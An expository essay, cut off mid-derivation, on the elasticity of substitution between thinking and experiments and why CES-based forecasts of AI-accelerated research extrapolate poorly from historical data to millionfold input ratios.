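# Extrapolating substitution elasticities to input ratios far beyond historical experience

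## What an elasticity of substitution measures and why AI forecasts use it

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production can replace another. Economists have used it since the 1930s, mostly for labour and capital. In recent years, AI forecasters have used it to estimate how fast research would go if AI systems supplied vastly more thinking while laboratories and computers stayed as they were. The answer depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

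Suppose a research group has two inputs, thinking and experiments. Thinking covers everything from choosing a hypothesis to writing code and interpreting results. If the group's thinking grows a millionfold but the number of experiments it can run stays the same, progress might barely speed up, because the group already understands its existing results and has to wait for new ones. Or the extra thinking might let the group design far better experiments, learn more from each, and settle many questions without running any. These guesses disagree about how well thinking can substitute for experiments, and the economics of production has precise terms for stating them.

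### Two elasticities that share a name

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while the other input stays the same. If the group's output is its pace of progress, the marginal product of thinking is how much faster the group progresses with one more hour of thought and the same experiments.

Output elasticity restates this in percentages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the percentage change in output when one input changes by one percent and the others stay fixed. If one percent more thinking brings 0.4 percent more progress, the output elasticity of thinking is 0.4. It also equals the input's share of total cost if the group buys its inputs in the cheapest workable mix and doubling both inputs doubles output (constant returns to scale). A group that meets both conditions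 and spends 40 percent of its budget on researchers has an output elasticity of thinking of 0.4.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, needs one more idea, the isoquant. An isoquant is the curve that joins all the combinations of two inputs yielding the same output. Moving along it, the group gives up some experiments and adds just enough thinking to keep progress constant. As experiments grow scarce, each remaining one becomes more valuable relative to an hour of thought. Write L for thinking, K for experiments, and F_L and F_K for their marginal products. Then σ compares two percentage changes along the curve:

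σ = d ln(L/K) / d ln(F_K/F_L)

The numerator is the change in the input ratio, and the denominator is the change in the relative marginal product. Suppose the group doubles its ratio of thinking to experiments. If σ is a constant 0.5, an experiment becomes four times as valuable relative to an hour of thought. If σ is a constant 2, it becomes only about 1.4 times as valuable. When σ is low, an input's relative value rises quickly as it becomes scarcer. According to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, Abba Lerner pointed out in 1933 that σ in effect describes how sharply the isoquant bends, with a sharper bend meaning a lower σ.

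Economists can observe the elasticity through prices. A group that minimises cost adjusts its mix of inputs until their relative marginal product matches their relative price. So if experiments become 10 percent more expensive relative to researchers' time, a group with σ = 0.5 raises its ratio of researchers' time to experiments by about 5 percent, and a group with σ = 2 raises it by about 20 percent.

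People often confuse output elasticity with the elasticity of substitution, σ, and the mistake matters for forecasts. Output elasticity measures how much progress responds to more thinking at the group's present mix of inputs, while σ measures how the relative value of thinking and experiments changes when the mix changes. Two groups can both have an output elasticity of 0.5 today but very different values of σ. A small increase in thinking would help both equally, but a large one would not, because σ determines how the output elasticity changes as thinking increases. *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth* (de La Grandville and Solow, 2016) gives the standard result in terms of income: with two inputs, constant returns and cost minimisation, the faster-growing input gains income share if σ is above one and loses it if σ is below one. When σ is below one, each further percent of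 the abundant input adds less and less to output.

### The constant-elasticity formula

Nothing in the definition obliges σ to be the same at every input ratio. The CES production function (the letters stand for "constant elasticity of substitution") adds that assumption:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, α is a weight between zero and one, and ρ is the substitution parameter, related to σ by σ = 1/(1−ρ), or equivalently ρ = (σ−1)/σ. Some textbooks and the HET Website give ρ the opposite sign, so that σ = 1/(1+ρ). The economics is the same, but a reader who moves between sources can easily mistake complements for substitutes.

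Three special cases show the range. To compare them, we measure thinking, experiments and progress relative to their present levels, so each starts at 1. We set α to 0.5 and hold experiments at 1.

| Case | σ | ρ | Output | Progress if thinking doubles | Progress if thinking grows a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 0 | toward −∞ | the smaller of K and L | 1 | 1 |
| Cobb–Douglas | 1 | 0 | K^0.5 × L^0.5 | 1.41 | 1,000 |
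| Perfect substitutes | infinite | 1 | 0.5K + 0.5L | 1.5 | about 500,000 |

With fixed proportions, every experiment needs one unit of thinking and can use no more, so extra thinkers sit idle. If the group lost half its experiments, no amount of extra thinking would restore its progress.

Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas introduced the Cobb–Douglas production function in 1928. Each input has a constant exponent, which is also its output elasticity. In this example, quadrupling the thinking always doubles progress, whether the group starts with ten researchers or ten million. A group that lost half its experiments could compensate by doubling its thinking. Experiments always matter, since progress is zero without them, but with any fixed number of experiments, enough thinking can raise progress to any level.

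If thinking and experiments are perfect substitutes, thinking replaces experiments at the same rate however few experiments remain. The group that lost half its experiments would need only 50 percent more thinking to make up for the loss, and it could do without experiments if it doubled its thinking.

Most of the argument about AI concerns values of σ between zero (fixed proportions) and one (Cobb–Douglas), where ρ is negative. Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put the elasticity between today's labour and capital at or below one, so the scarcer of the two constrains output. Under CES, if σ is even slightly below one, output has a ceiling when only one input grows.

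The formula also makes the difference between the two elasticities easy to see. The output elasticity of thinking under CES is

(1−α)L^ρ / [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]

At the starting point, where both inputs equal 1, the output elasticity of thinking is 0.5 for every value of ρ. If thinking then grows a hundredfold while experiments stay fixed, the elasticity falls to 0.14 for ρ = −0.4 (σ of about 0.71), stays at 0.5 for ρ = 0, and rises to 0.86 for ρ = 0.4. So even if the group measured perfectly how much one percent more thinking helps today, it would not know how much another one percent would help after a hundredfold expansion.

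Research has more than two inputs. Cunningham and colleagues separate human labour, computing power for experiments, computing power for running AI systems, and data. With three or more inputs, economists have several competing definitions of σ, and according to HET Website, a pair of inputs can count as complements under one definition and substitutes under another. Two-input models avoid this problem by combining inputs into two groups, so their σ depends partly on which inputs the modeller puts in each group.

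### Where the formula came from

Nobody designed these tools for extreme ratios. The British economist John Hicks, in *The Theory of Wages*, published in 1932, wanted to know how the division of income changes when one factor of production grows. He showed that more of one factor always raises the absolute income of the others taken together. Whether it raises their share of the total is a separate matter, and for this he introduced σ. For constant returns he wrote it as

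σ = F_L × F_K / (Y × F_KL)

where F_KL is the amount by which a little more of one input raises the marginal product of the other. If extra experiments make each hour of thought much more productive, F_KL is large and σ is low. Joan Robinson arrived at the concept independently in 1933. She observed that to assume diminishing marginal productivity is to assume that σ is less than infinite.

The constant-elasticity form became widely known among economists in 1961, through a paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. They began by comparing the same industries in different countries, plotting the logarithm of output per worker against the logarithm of the wage. The points lay close to a straight line, usually with a slope below one.

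Under constant returns, σ equals the percentage rise in output per worker that goes with a one-percent rise in labour's marginal product. If employers pay workers their marginal product, the wage can stand in for it, and the slope of that line estimates σ. The slope would be zero under fixed proportions, because output per worker would not respond to wages, and one under Cobb–Douglas. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so taking it literally means treating σ as constant, and solving for the production function with constant σ gives the CES formula.

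The CES function spread partly because it was convenient. With one extra parameter, it covered fixed proportions, Cobb–Douglas and everything between. Its relative marginal product, F_K/F_L = [α/(1−α)] × (L/K)^(1/σ), is linear in logarithms, so anyone with data on prices and quantities could estimate σ by ordinary regression. Biddle's archival history of the collaboration, *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020), treats the function as a case of multiple simultaneous discovery and describes its diffusion as broad and rapid. According to Nerlove's *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions* (1967), the function's four promoters had in mind questions about the stability of growth paths, international trade and factor prices.

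The regression showed that a straight line fitted the wages and output those countries actually had, but it could not show that the line stays straight a thousand or a million times further out. It was therefore not evidence about extreme ratios, and neither was the convenience.

### Why AI makes extreme ratios a practical question

For most of economic history the gap did not matter much, because inputs tended to grow together, as they have even in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025. These are rough proxies for research inputs, because many employees do no research and many chips serve customers. On those figures, the number of people per chip has fallen by roughly 10 to 40 percent a year, a small change compared with those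 forecasters now consider.

AI systems that can do research would break the pattern. A laboratory must spend decades training a human researcher or hire one from another employer, but it can copy an AI system immediately and run the copies at faster than human speed. For a laboratory of a thousand people, a millionfold increase in cognitive labor would be equivalent to having a billion researchers, which twenty million copies running at fifty times human speed would supply. But new chip factories take years to build, and a month-long training run still takes a month however many AI systems need the result.

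Early signs of the shift are visible, though the changes so far are much smaller than a millionfold. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from single-digit thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems. That forecast is an opinion, but there is firmer evidence in an OpenAI chart described by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The median researcher there used about $50 of coding-agent work a day in April 2026 and about $600 in late August. Spending is an imperfect measure of how much thinking the agents do, because it depends on price as well as quantity. The agents also run on chips that the laboratory could have used for experiments.

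Although AI systems run on chips, better software could multiply their thinking while the supply of chips stays fixed. More efficient algorithms let the same hardware run more copies, faster copies or more capable ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If AI systems themselves find such improvements, each round of progress makes more thinking available for the next. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for the possibility that this loop keeps accelerating without additional hardware.

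The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree that this is certain. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration only if certain output elasticities are large enough. The effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, plus the product of the effect of algorithms on AI capability and the effect of capability on the rate of discovery, must exceed one. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's economists identify the effect of capability on discovery as the most uncertain relationship in the model.

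A forecaster who could measure these output elasticities directly would not need σ to judge whether progress is self-reinforcing today, and Cunningham and colleagues recommend measuring them. But they also point out that an acceleration need not last, because the elasticities can fall as some input becomes a bottleneck. Forecasts use σ because how fast the elasticities fall, and how far the acceleration gets first, depends on substitution.

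Forethought applies the CES formula to AI research, with L as the cognitive labour of AI systems, K as the computing power available for research, and Y as the pace of software progress. Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, so sceptics of a software explosion have borrowed values from studies of labour and capital elsewhere in the economy. Forethought estimates that these values would cap software progress at between two and about a hundred times its present speed, even with unlimited AI researchers.

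Those caps are based on estimates from settings where, according to Forethought, the ratio of labour to capital often varied by only about a factor of two. The forecasts apply these estimates to a ratio that might change by a factor of a million. It is unclear how well estimates from the smaller range apply to the larger one.

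## How elasticities are estimated and over what range of ratios

Economists cannot observe isoquants directly, so they infer σ from how firms' purchases of inputs respond to prices. The estimates that forecasters use for AI come from some version of this method, as does the first estimate for AI laboratories themselves.

### From prices to σ

Take a firm that rents capital K at a price r and hires labour L at a wage w. At the cheapest mix, F_K/F_L equals r/w. Putting the CES expression for F_K/F_L into that condition and taking logarithms gives

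ln(K/L) = σ ln[α/(1−α)] + σ ln(w/r)

Under CES, the first term on the right is a constant, so a graph of ln(K/L) against ln(w/r) is a straight line with slope σ. Some economists instead put relative spending, ln(rK/wL), on the left, which makes the slope σ − 1.

The equation also implies that extreme ratios are hard to observe by this method. When the relative price changes by some factor, the input ratio changes by that factor raised to the power σ. With σ at 0.5, doubling the relative wage raises capital per worker by only 41 percent, and a thousandfold change in the input ratio would require a millionfold change in the relative price. Price differences therefore produce the narrowest range of ratios for strong complements, the inputs most likely to form a bottleneck.

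### Factories in towns with different wages

*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) provides one of the most prominent estimates in the AI debate. It uses the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants in each census year. Wages differ between local labour markets, while firms can buy equipment on a national market, so the local wage serves as a proxy for the price of labour relative to equipment. These wage differences persist, with a correlation of 0.93 between local wages in 1990 and 2000, so the comparison should capture how plants adjust to permanently higher or lower wages.

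The plant-level regressions come from Raval's *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology* (2018). Comparing plants in the same industry and year gave a σ of 0.3 to 0.5. High-wage areas may also have different technology or unusually skilled workers, which could bias these estimates. Oberfield and Raval therefore also made estimates using only the part of the wage differences that they could trace to outside causes, such as a pleasant climate (people accept lower pay to live there) or the nationwide growth of an area's non-manufacturing industries. These estimates ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6.

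A whole sector can substitute more easily than any of its plants. When wages rise, each plant shifts somewhat towards machinery, and plants that already rely on machinery also take customers from plants that rely on labour. In the simplest version of the model,

σ_sector = (1−χ) σ_plant + χε

where ε is the elasticity of demand for a plant's goods, and χ measures how much plants differ in their mix of inputs. χ is zero if all plants use the same mix and one if every plant uses only capital or only labour. Within industries it averages about 0.1, so the second channel adds a moderate amount. After allowing for purchased materials and for shifts between industries, Oberfield and Raval arrive at 0.72 for manufacturing in 1987.

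The often-quoted figure of 0.7 comes from the 2014 working paper of the same title, in which Oberfield and Raval (2014) described the elasticity as stable since 1970. In the published version, they report a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and a slight decline. When they allow all the components to vary by year, the estimate falls from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007. In the working paper, they also found a substantially higher elasticity in less-developed countries. So even for ordinary capital and labour, σ differs between places and changes over twenty years, without any extreme change in the input ratio.

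The two economists define the sector's elasticity as the sector's response to a small change in relative prices, starting from the plants that exist at the time. They impose no formula for the sector's output, and they do not assume that the elasticity stays constant. A forecaster who puts 0.7 into a CES function and lets one input grow a millionfold adds that assumption.

A rough calculation from χ shows that the ratios in these data vary widely between plants. If capital accounts for 30 percent of an industry's combined capital and labour costs, a χ of 0.1 implies that plants' capital shares have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. A plant one standard deviation above the average then spends a little over four times as much on capital, per dollar of wages, as a plant one standard deviation below. Local wages account for only a small part of that gap. Even if one town paid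 twice the wages of another, with a σ of 0.4 its plants would use only 32 percent more capital per worker. The rest of the gap comes from differences between plants that are unrelated to prices, so it is little use for estimating σ.

### Half a century of estimates

Estimates from other countries, periods and equations vary widely. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 published studies. The mean is 0.9 when each study has equal weight, which makes Cobb–Douglas (an elasticity of one) look like a fair approximation, but they argue that this impression is mostly an artefact.

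A large part of the problem is publication bias. Since σ cannot be negative, a researcher who gets a negative estimate from noisy data knows that something has gone wrong and tries another specification. An estimate that is too high by the same amount looks plausible, and the researcher publishes it. The bias should therefore be worst in imprecise studies. Gechert and colleagues test for this by regressing each estimate on its standard error:

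estimate = σ₀ + γ × (standard error)

Without publication bias, γ should be zero, because chance would push imprecise estimates down as often as up. The estimated γ is about 0.9. The intercept σ₀, which is the value to expect from a perfectly precise study, is about 0.5. Several methods that do not assume a straight line give values between 0.43 and 0.55. The number of estimates also jumps suspiciously at the conventional threshold for statistical significance, a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 1.96. In a narrow band around that value, 30 estimates lie above it and 9 below.

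The team then gives more weight to what it considers better methods, which lowers the mean to 0.3, with a 95 percent upper bound of 0.6. This last step is more debatable, as the team acknowledges that best practice is subjective. It depends mainly on preferring comparisons across industries to comparisons across countries, and equations that use the price of capital to equations that use only the wage. Equations based on the wage give a mean of 1.1, and those based on the rental price of capital give 0.5. If the CES model held and the data were accurate, both would give the same σ. With a gap that large, some of the assumptions must fail, but we can't tell which from the gap alone.

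Economists have good reason to avoid cross-country comparisons, but avoiding them narrows the range of input ratios from which they can extrapolate. Wages differ far more between rich and poor countries than between two American towns, so comparing countries covers a wider range of ratios. But rich and poor countries also differ in efficiency and product prices, and if those differences are correlated with wages, they can push the estimated elasticity up.

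### When technology changes along with prices

The equation for σ has treated α as fixed and has left out any change in how productive each input is. Let A_L and A_K stand for the efficiency of labour and capital, so that a worker with twice the A_L counts as two workers. The equation becomes

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln(A_L/A_K)

Economists call a change in A_L/A_K biased technical change because it alters how useful labor is relative to capital. They have data on wages and rental prices, but they cannot observe A_L/A_K.

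Suppose that over twenty years the wage doubles relative to the price of capital, and capital per worker rises by 41 percent. If labour's efficiency relative to capital's, A_L/A_K, did not change, σ is 0.5. If it rose by 26 percent, σ is 0.25. If it rose to 2.8 times its initial level, σ is 2, because labour's higher price pushed firms towards capital while its much higher productivity pushed them back towards labour. The same data therefore fit strong complements and strong substitutes equally well. A longer history does not solve the problem, because each additional year adds another unknown value of A_L/A_K.

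Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, showed that, in Oberfield and Raval's summary, a time series of output, inputs and marginal products is not enough to identify σ. An economist must also either assume something about the path of technical change or find price movements that are independent of it.

Most work on national time series assumes that relative efficiency stays constant or changes at a steady rate. Economists disagree about how well this works. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, generated artificial data with a known σ and identified conditions under which σ and the bias of technical change can be recovered together. Oberfield and Raval cite the same work as evidence that the true elasticity is hard to obtain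 even under the usual assumptions. The two readings are compatible, since a method can succeed in favourable conditions and fail in ordinary ones. Gechert and colleagues find that assumptions about technical change make little systematic difference to estimates across the literature, but this finding is about averages, and the assumption can still determine the estimate from a single short dataset.

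Factories compared within the same year have access to the same national technology, and the outside causes of local wages should be unrelated to that technology's bias. But this comparison leaves out any new technology that people would invent in response to a nationwide change in prices. Oberfield and Raval show in a model that if σ is below one with technology held fixed, the long-run elasticity lies between that value and one. So σ also depends on how long inventors have had to respond.

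### Four AI laboratories

None of these studies concerns research, but Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied the same method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their regressions use 27 firm-years (a firm-year is one laboratory in one year), although the coverage they list adds up to 25. They assume that AI contributed no cognitive labour before 2025, so labour means human staff, H.

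The simpler of the two estimates of σ comes from regressing the log ratio of research compute to researchers, ln(K_res/H), on ln(w/r), where w is the average wage and r is the rental price of a given amount of computation. The regression includes a separate constant for each laboratory to allow for lasting differences between firms. The estimate is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

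The alternative rests on the idea that researchers need experiments at close to the scale of the best current models. As those models grow, each such experiment takes more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore define the second input as the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute, K_tra. Cost minimisation then gives

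ln(K_res/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln K_tra

and the estimate of σ becomes −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of fixed proportions.

An example with invented round numbers shows how the same purchases can give such different estimates of σ. Suppose wages stay flat while the price of compute falls tenfold, and a laboratory responds by using 380 times as much research compute per worker. This implies a σ of 2.58. Now suppose that frontier training runs grew a thousandfold over the same period, and measure the input in near-frontier experiments instead of compute. Each experiment needs a thousand times as much compute, so it costs a hundred times as much, yet the number of experiments per worker has fallen only to 38 percent of its former level. This implies a σ of about 0.2.

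The equation with K_tra has the same form as the one for biased technical change, with training compute in place of A_L/A_K. As frontier models grow, each unit of research compute covers a smaller part of an experiment, which has the same effect as a loss of efficiency. The simpler version assumes no such loss, and the alternative assumes a loss exactly proportional to the growth of training runs. The estimate of σ moves from one extreme to the other depending on the assumption, as we would expect from Diamond and colleagues' result.

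The matter is hard to settle with these data, because Whitfill and Wu had to fill in much of them. Headcounts include staff who do no research. Actual wage bills exist for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and the rest come from job postings, salary websites and similar sources. The research compute figures are the coarsest, because they rest on a press report that put OpenAI's ratio of research to training spending at 1:3 in 2024, which Whitfill and Wu applied to every laboratory in every year.

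The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute is especially damaging to the experiments version because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, as Whitfill and Wu point out in a footnote. The ratio of experiments to workers can then change only when headcount changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, and once it cancels, the estimate of −0.10 means that headcount hardly moved with relative prices at a given scale of training. This would happen if laboratories needed experiments and researchers in fixed proportions, but also if they hired as fast as their funding allowed and ignored the price of compute.

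Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The simpler one has better data, but they argue that if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, and the estimate changes drastically. The imputation weakens that argument because it makes training compute three times research compute in their data. Adding training compute to the regression therefore explains research compute partly with itself, which would shift the estimate even if the simpler version were correct.

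Their checks vary the sample and the way they calculate prices. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | Firm-years | σ with research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
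| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an outside cause of price changes | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Every estimate for experiments is close to zero or below it, so Whitfill and Wu can fairly describe those results as qualitatively similar throughout. That description is too generous for research compute. With the different calculation of compute prices, σ falls from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements. With the sample from 2020 onwards, it is within one standard error of one. The standard errors probably understate the uncertainty, because they allow for correlated errors within each firm, and four firms are too few to do that reliably. When Whitfill and Wu simulate mistakes in their data, the standard errors of the main estimates roughly double, to 0.66 and 0.42.

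### A wide range that did not help

The laboratories' data cover a much wider range than the factory studies' data. Over the decade, the price of compute fell dramatically relative to wages, and training runs grew by orders of magnitude. These large movements do not estimate σ more precisely than a modest wage gap between two towns, because the price of compute and the scale of training moved together year after year. When compute per worker rises, the regression cannot separate the effect of cheaper compute from the effect of larger models. A twofold price difference with a known outside cause can be more informative about σ than a thousandfold trend that coincides with another. To separate the two effects, the data would have to include laboratories that faced cheaper compute without training larger models, or the reverse.

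The range also extends in the wrong direction for forecasts of AI takeoff. Compute per researcher at the laboratories rose over the decade, whereas the forecasts concern a sudden abundance of thinking per unit of compute. The ratio would therefore start near the compute-rich end of the record, move back through levels that laboratories last saw years ago, when models were far smaller, and then go far beyond them. If near-frontier experiments are the right input, the direction is correct, since headcount grew while the imputed number of experiments stayed the same, but the observed range is then only as wide as the growth in staff.

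Finally, these data measure labour by headcount, and Whitfill and Wu treat all workers as alike. A laboratory that wanted more thinking could get it mostly by hiring more people, because it could not hire a researcher who thinks fifty times faster, or one much more able than anybody in the field. Faster thinking might substitute for experiments in ways that a larger staff cannot, for instance by letting researchers analyse each result before the next experiment starts. Greater ability might let a laboratory learn the same thing from a smaller experiment. AI systems could add to research through greater numbers, speed and ability, but an elasticity estimated from headcount measures only the effect of numbers.

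## What constant elasticity predicts at a millionfold, and why nearby data cannot confirm it

If a laboratory knew its elasticity of substitution exactly, for AI researchers as well as human ones, and that elasticity were the same at every input ratio, the CES formula would give a definite forecast for any amount of thinking. But functions whose forecasts differ a thousandfold at extreme ratios can be nearly identical close to today's ratio, so a function that fits perfectly there can still be wrong further out.

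### Where the ceiling comes from

Hold experiments K at 1, and measure thinking L and progress Y relative to their present levels. The CES formula becomes

Y = [α + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as L grows. With ρ = −0.4, it falls from 1 to 0.16 when thinking has grown a hundredfold, and to 0.004 when thinking has grown a millionfold. Eventually the term for thinking is too small to matter, and only α remains inside the brackets:

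ceiling = α^(1/ρ)

Since α is below one and the exponent is negative, the ceiling is always above the present pace of progress. There is no ceiling if ρ is zero or positive.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling, α = 0.3 | Ceiling, α = 0.5 | Ceiling, α = 0.7 | Progress at a millionfold, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 20 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 412 | 32 | 5.9 | 24 |
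| −0.1 | 0.91 | 169,000 | 1,024 | 35 | 109 |

The caps on software progress that Forethought derived from economists' estimates come from this formula with α = 0.5.

For α = 0.5, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which grows without limit as σ approaches one. Adding 0.01 to σ raises the ceiling by about 8 percent when σ is 0.7 and more than doubles it when σ is 0.9. Among the averages from Gechert and colleagues' survey, the uncorrected 0.9 implies a ceiling of 512 times the present pace, the bias-corrected 0.5 implies 2 times, and the team's preferred 0.3 implies 1.3 times.

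A ceiling is also a poor guide to the pace of progress at a given amount of thinking. With ρ = −0.4, progress reaches half its ceiling when thinking has grown 17-fold. With ρ = −0.2 that takes 14,000 times as much thinking, and with ρ = −0.1 about 280 billion times as much. The ceiling of 1,024 in the last row of the table is therefore almost irrelevant to a forecast for a millionfold increase, at which progress would be 109 times its present pace and still rising.

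If thinking grows a thousandfold, progress is 10 times its present pace with ρ = −0.2 and 32 times with ρ = 0, which is already a large difference to anyone preparing for it. At a hundred-thousandfold, the figures are 20 and 316. Forethought says the predictions for ρ between −0.2 and 0 do not differ significantly until thinking has grown by about five orders of magnitude, but this understates the gap at smaller increases.

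Constant elasticity remains a common assumption in this field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, models AI research as a set of tasks that combine with a constant σ between zero and one. This σ measures substitution between tasks rather than between thinking and experiments, as in the CES formula above, but the model also assumes that σ stays the same when some inputs grow far more than others. Whitfill and Wu list the CES form among the simplifying assumptions behind their estimates for AI laboratories. With α = 0.5, their estimate of σ = 2.58 would imply that a millionfold increase in thinking speeds up progress about 320,000 times, while their alternative estimate, which is indistinguishable from zero, would imply no speed-up.

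### Counting growth from a baseline

The weight α looks like a fixed property of research, but it is the output elasticity of experiments at the moment the counting starts, so its value depends on when that is. The normalised CES function makes the dependence explicit. Write K₀, L₀ and Y₀ for the baseline amounts, and π₀ for the output elasticity of K at the baseline:

Y/Y₀ = [π₀(K/K₀)^ρ + (1−π₀)(L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

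Irmen and Klump (2007), in *Factor Substitution, Income Distribution, and Growth in a Generalized Neoclassical Model*, use an equivalent form for capital and labour. They fix capital per worker, output per worker and the relative marginal product at one point, and then vary only σ. In this form the ceiling is π₀^(1/ρ) times baseline output.

The laboratory with ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5 has a ceiling of 5.7 times its present pace. If it had started with a tenth of its present thinking and the same experiments, its pace would have been 0.24 of today's. The output elasticity of experiments would have been 0.28 instead of 0.5, and the ceiling would have been 23 times the pace at that time. If its thinking instead grows tenfold from today, the elasticity rises to 0.72 and the ceiling is 2.3 times the pace it has then reached. All three points lie on one curve with the same absolute ceiling, but a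 forecaster who used α = 0.5 at each of them would be describing three different curves.

This confusion came up in a discussion of the Forethought note. A commenter imagined a world with today's computers but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than a typical employee. With ρ = −0.4, people in that world could apply the formula and conclude that billions of superintelligent AIs would make progress only about four times faster than Bob does. That conclusion is clearly wrong, because today's laboratories already make progress far more than four times faster than Bob would. The note's author replied that Bob could not use the computers he already had, so the output elasticity of compute in his world would be near zero instead of 0.5.

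The arithmetic supports the reply. If today's laboratory has a thousand researchers, Bob supplies a ten-thousandth of its thinking. On the curve with ρ = −0.4, π₀ in his world is about 0.025, so the ceiling is about 10,600 times Bob's pace, and today's laboratory is about 1,900 times faster than he is. The formula can fit Bob's case only if doubling his computing power would hardly help him, which the author found plausible. For a milder case, a company whose staff all think ten times slower than OpenAI's, he conceded that more compute would probably still help, for example through automated searches over model designs. If he is right, then when thinking is scarce, compute can replace it more easily than ρ = −0.4 allows.

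He defended α = 0.5 for today's laboratories by arguing that they pay the best researchers very high salaries while those researchers keep asking for more compute, so both inputs must be valuable at the margin. This is a reasonable argument against α near zero or one, but it does not distinguish 0.3 from 0.7. With ρ = −0.2, changing α from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 412 to 5.9.

### The same functions at twofold and at a millionfold

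The next table compares three values of ρ with α fixed at 0.5. The corresponding elasticities are 0.71, 1 and 1.25.

| Growth in thinking | Progress, ρ = −0.4 | Progress, ρ = 0 | Progress, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 32 | 96 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 1,000 | 42,000 |

The highest figure is less than 4 percent above the lowest after a doubling, but more than 7,000 times the lowest after a millionfold increase.

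An approximation for small changes shows why the curves start out so close together. Let u be the natural logarithm of L, so that u is zero today. Then

ln Y ≈ (1−α)u + ½α(1−α)ρu²

The first term, which dominates when u is small, does not contain ρ. Irmen and Klump likewise note that σ has no first-order effect on income at the baseline. With α = 0.5, the second term is ρu²/8. Changing ρ from 0 to −0.4 therefore lowers progress by only 0.05 percent if thinking grows by 10 percent, and by 2.4 percent if thinking doubles.

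The curves also never cross again. According to Irmen and Klump, a theorem in de La Grandville and Klump's *Economic Growth and the Elasticity of Substitution* (2000) establishes that a higher σ gives higher output at every ratio other than the baseline. So as the ratio moves further from the baseline, the output error from a wrong σ keeps growing in the same direction.

A laboratory could tell ρ = −0.4 from ρ = 0 after a doubling only if it measured its pace of progress to within 2 percent while nothing else changed. Probably no measure of research progress is that accurate. Even that accuracy would not be enough if the laboratory were unsure of α, because a Cobb–Douglas function in which thinking has an exponent of 0.465 instead of 0.5 matches the CES curve with ρ = −0.4 exactly at L = 1 and L = 2. Between those points, the two differ by at most 0.6 percent. At a millionfold increase, the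 Cobb–Douglas function gives 620 and the CES curve gives 5.6.

Relative prices are more informative about σ than output is. When thinking doubles, an experiment becomes twice as valuable relative to an hour of thought if ρ is zero, and 2.6 times as valuable if ρ is −0.4. Good data can detect this difference of about a third, which is one reason economists estimate σ from prices and purchases. If σ were constant, a careful estimate from prices might be enough, since knowing that σ lay between 0.66 and 0.76 would put the ceiling for α = 0.5 between 3.8 and 9. The more basic problem is that the laboratory has no evidence that σ stays constant beyond its data.

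### A forecast needs the whole path of σ

We can calculate exactly how progress depends on σ even if σ is not constant. Let u now be ln(L/K), which is the same as before while K stays at 1, and let s be the output elasticity of thinking. The only assumption about scale is constant returns.

By the definition of an output elasticity, a small step du in the log of thinking raises the log of progress by s × du. Adding up all the steps from today's ratio gives

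ln(Y/Y₀) = ∫ s du

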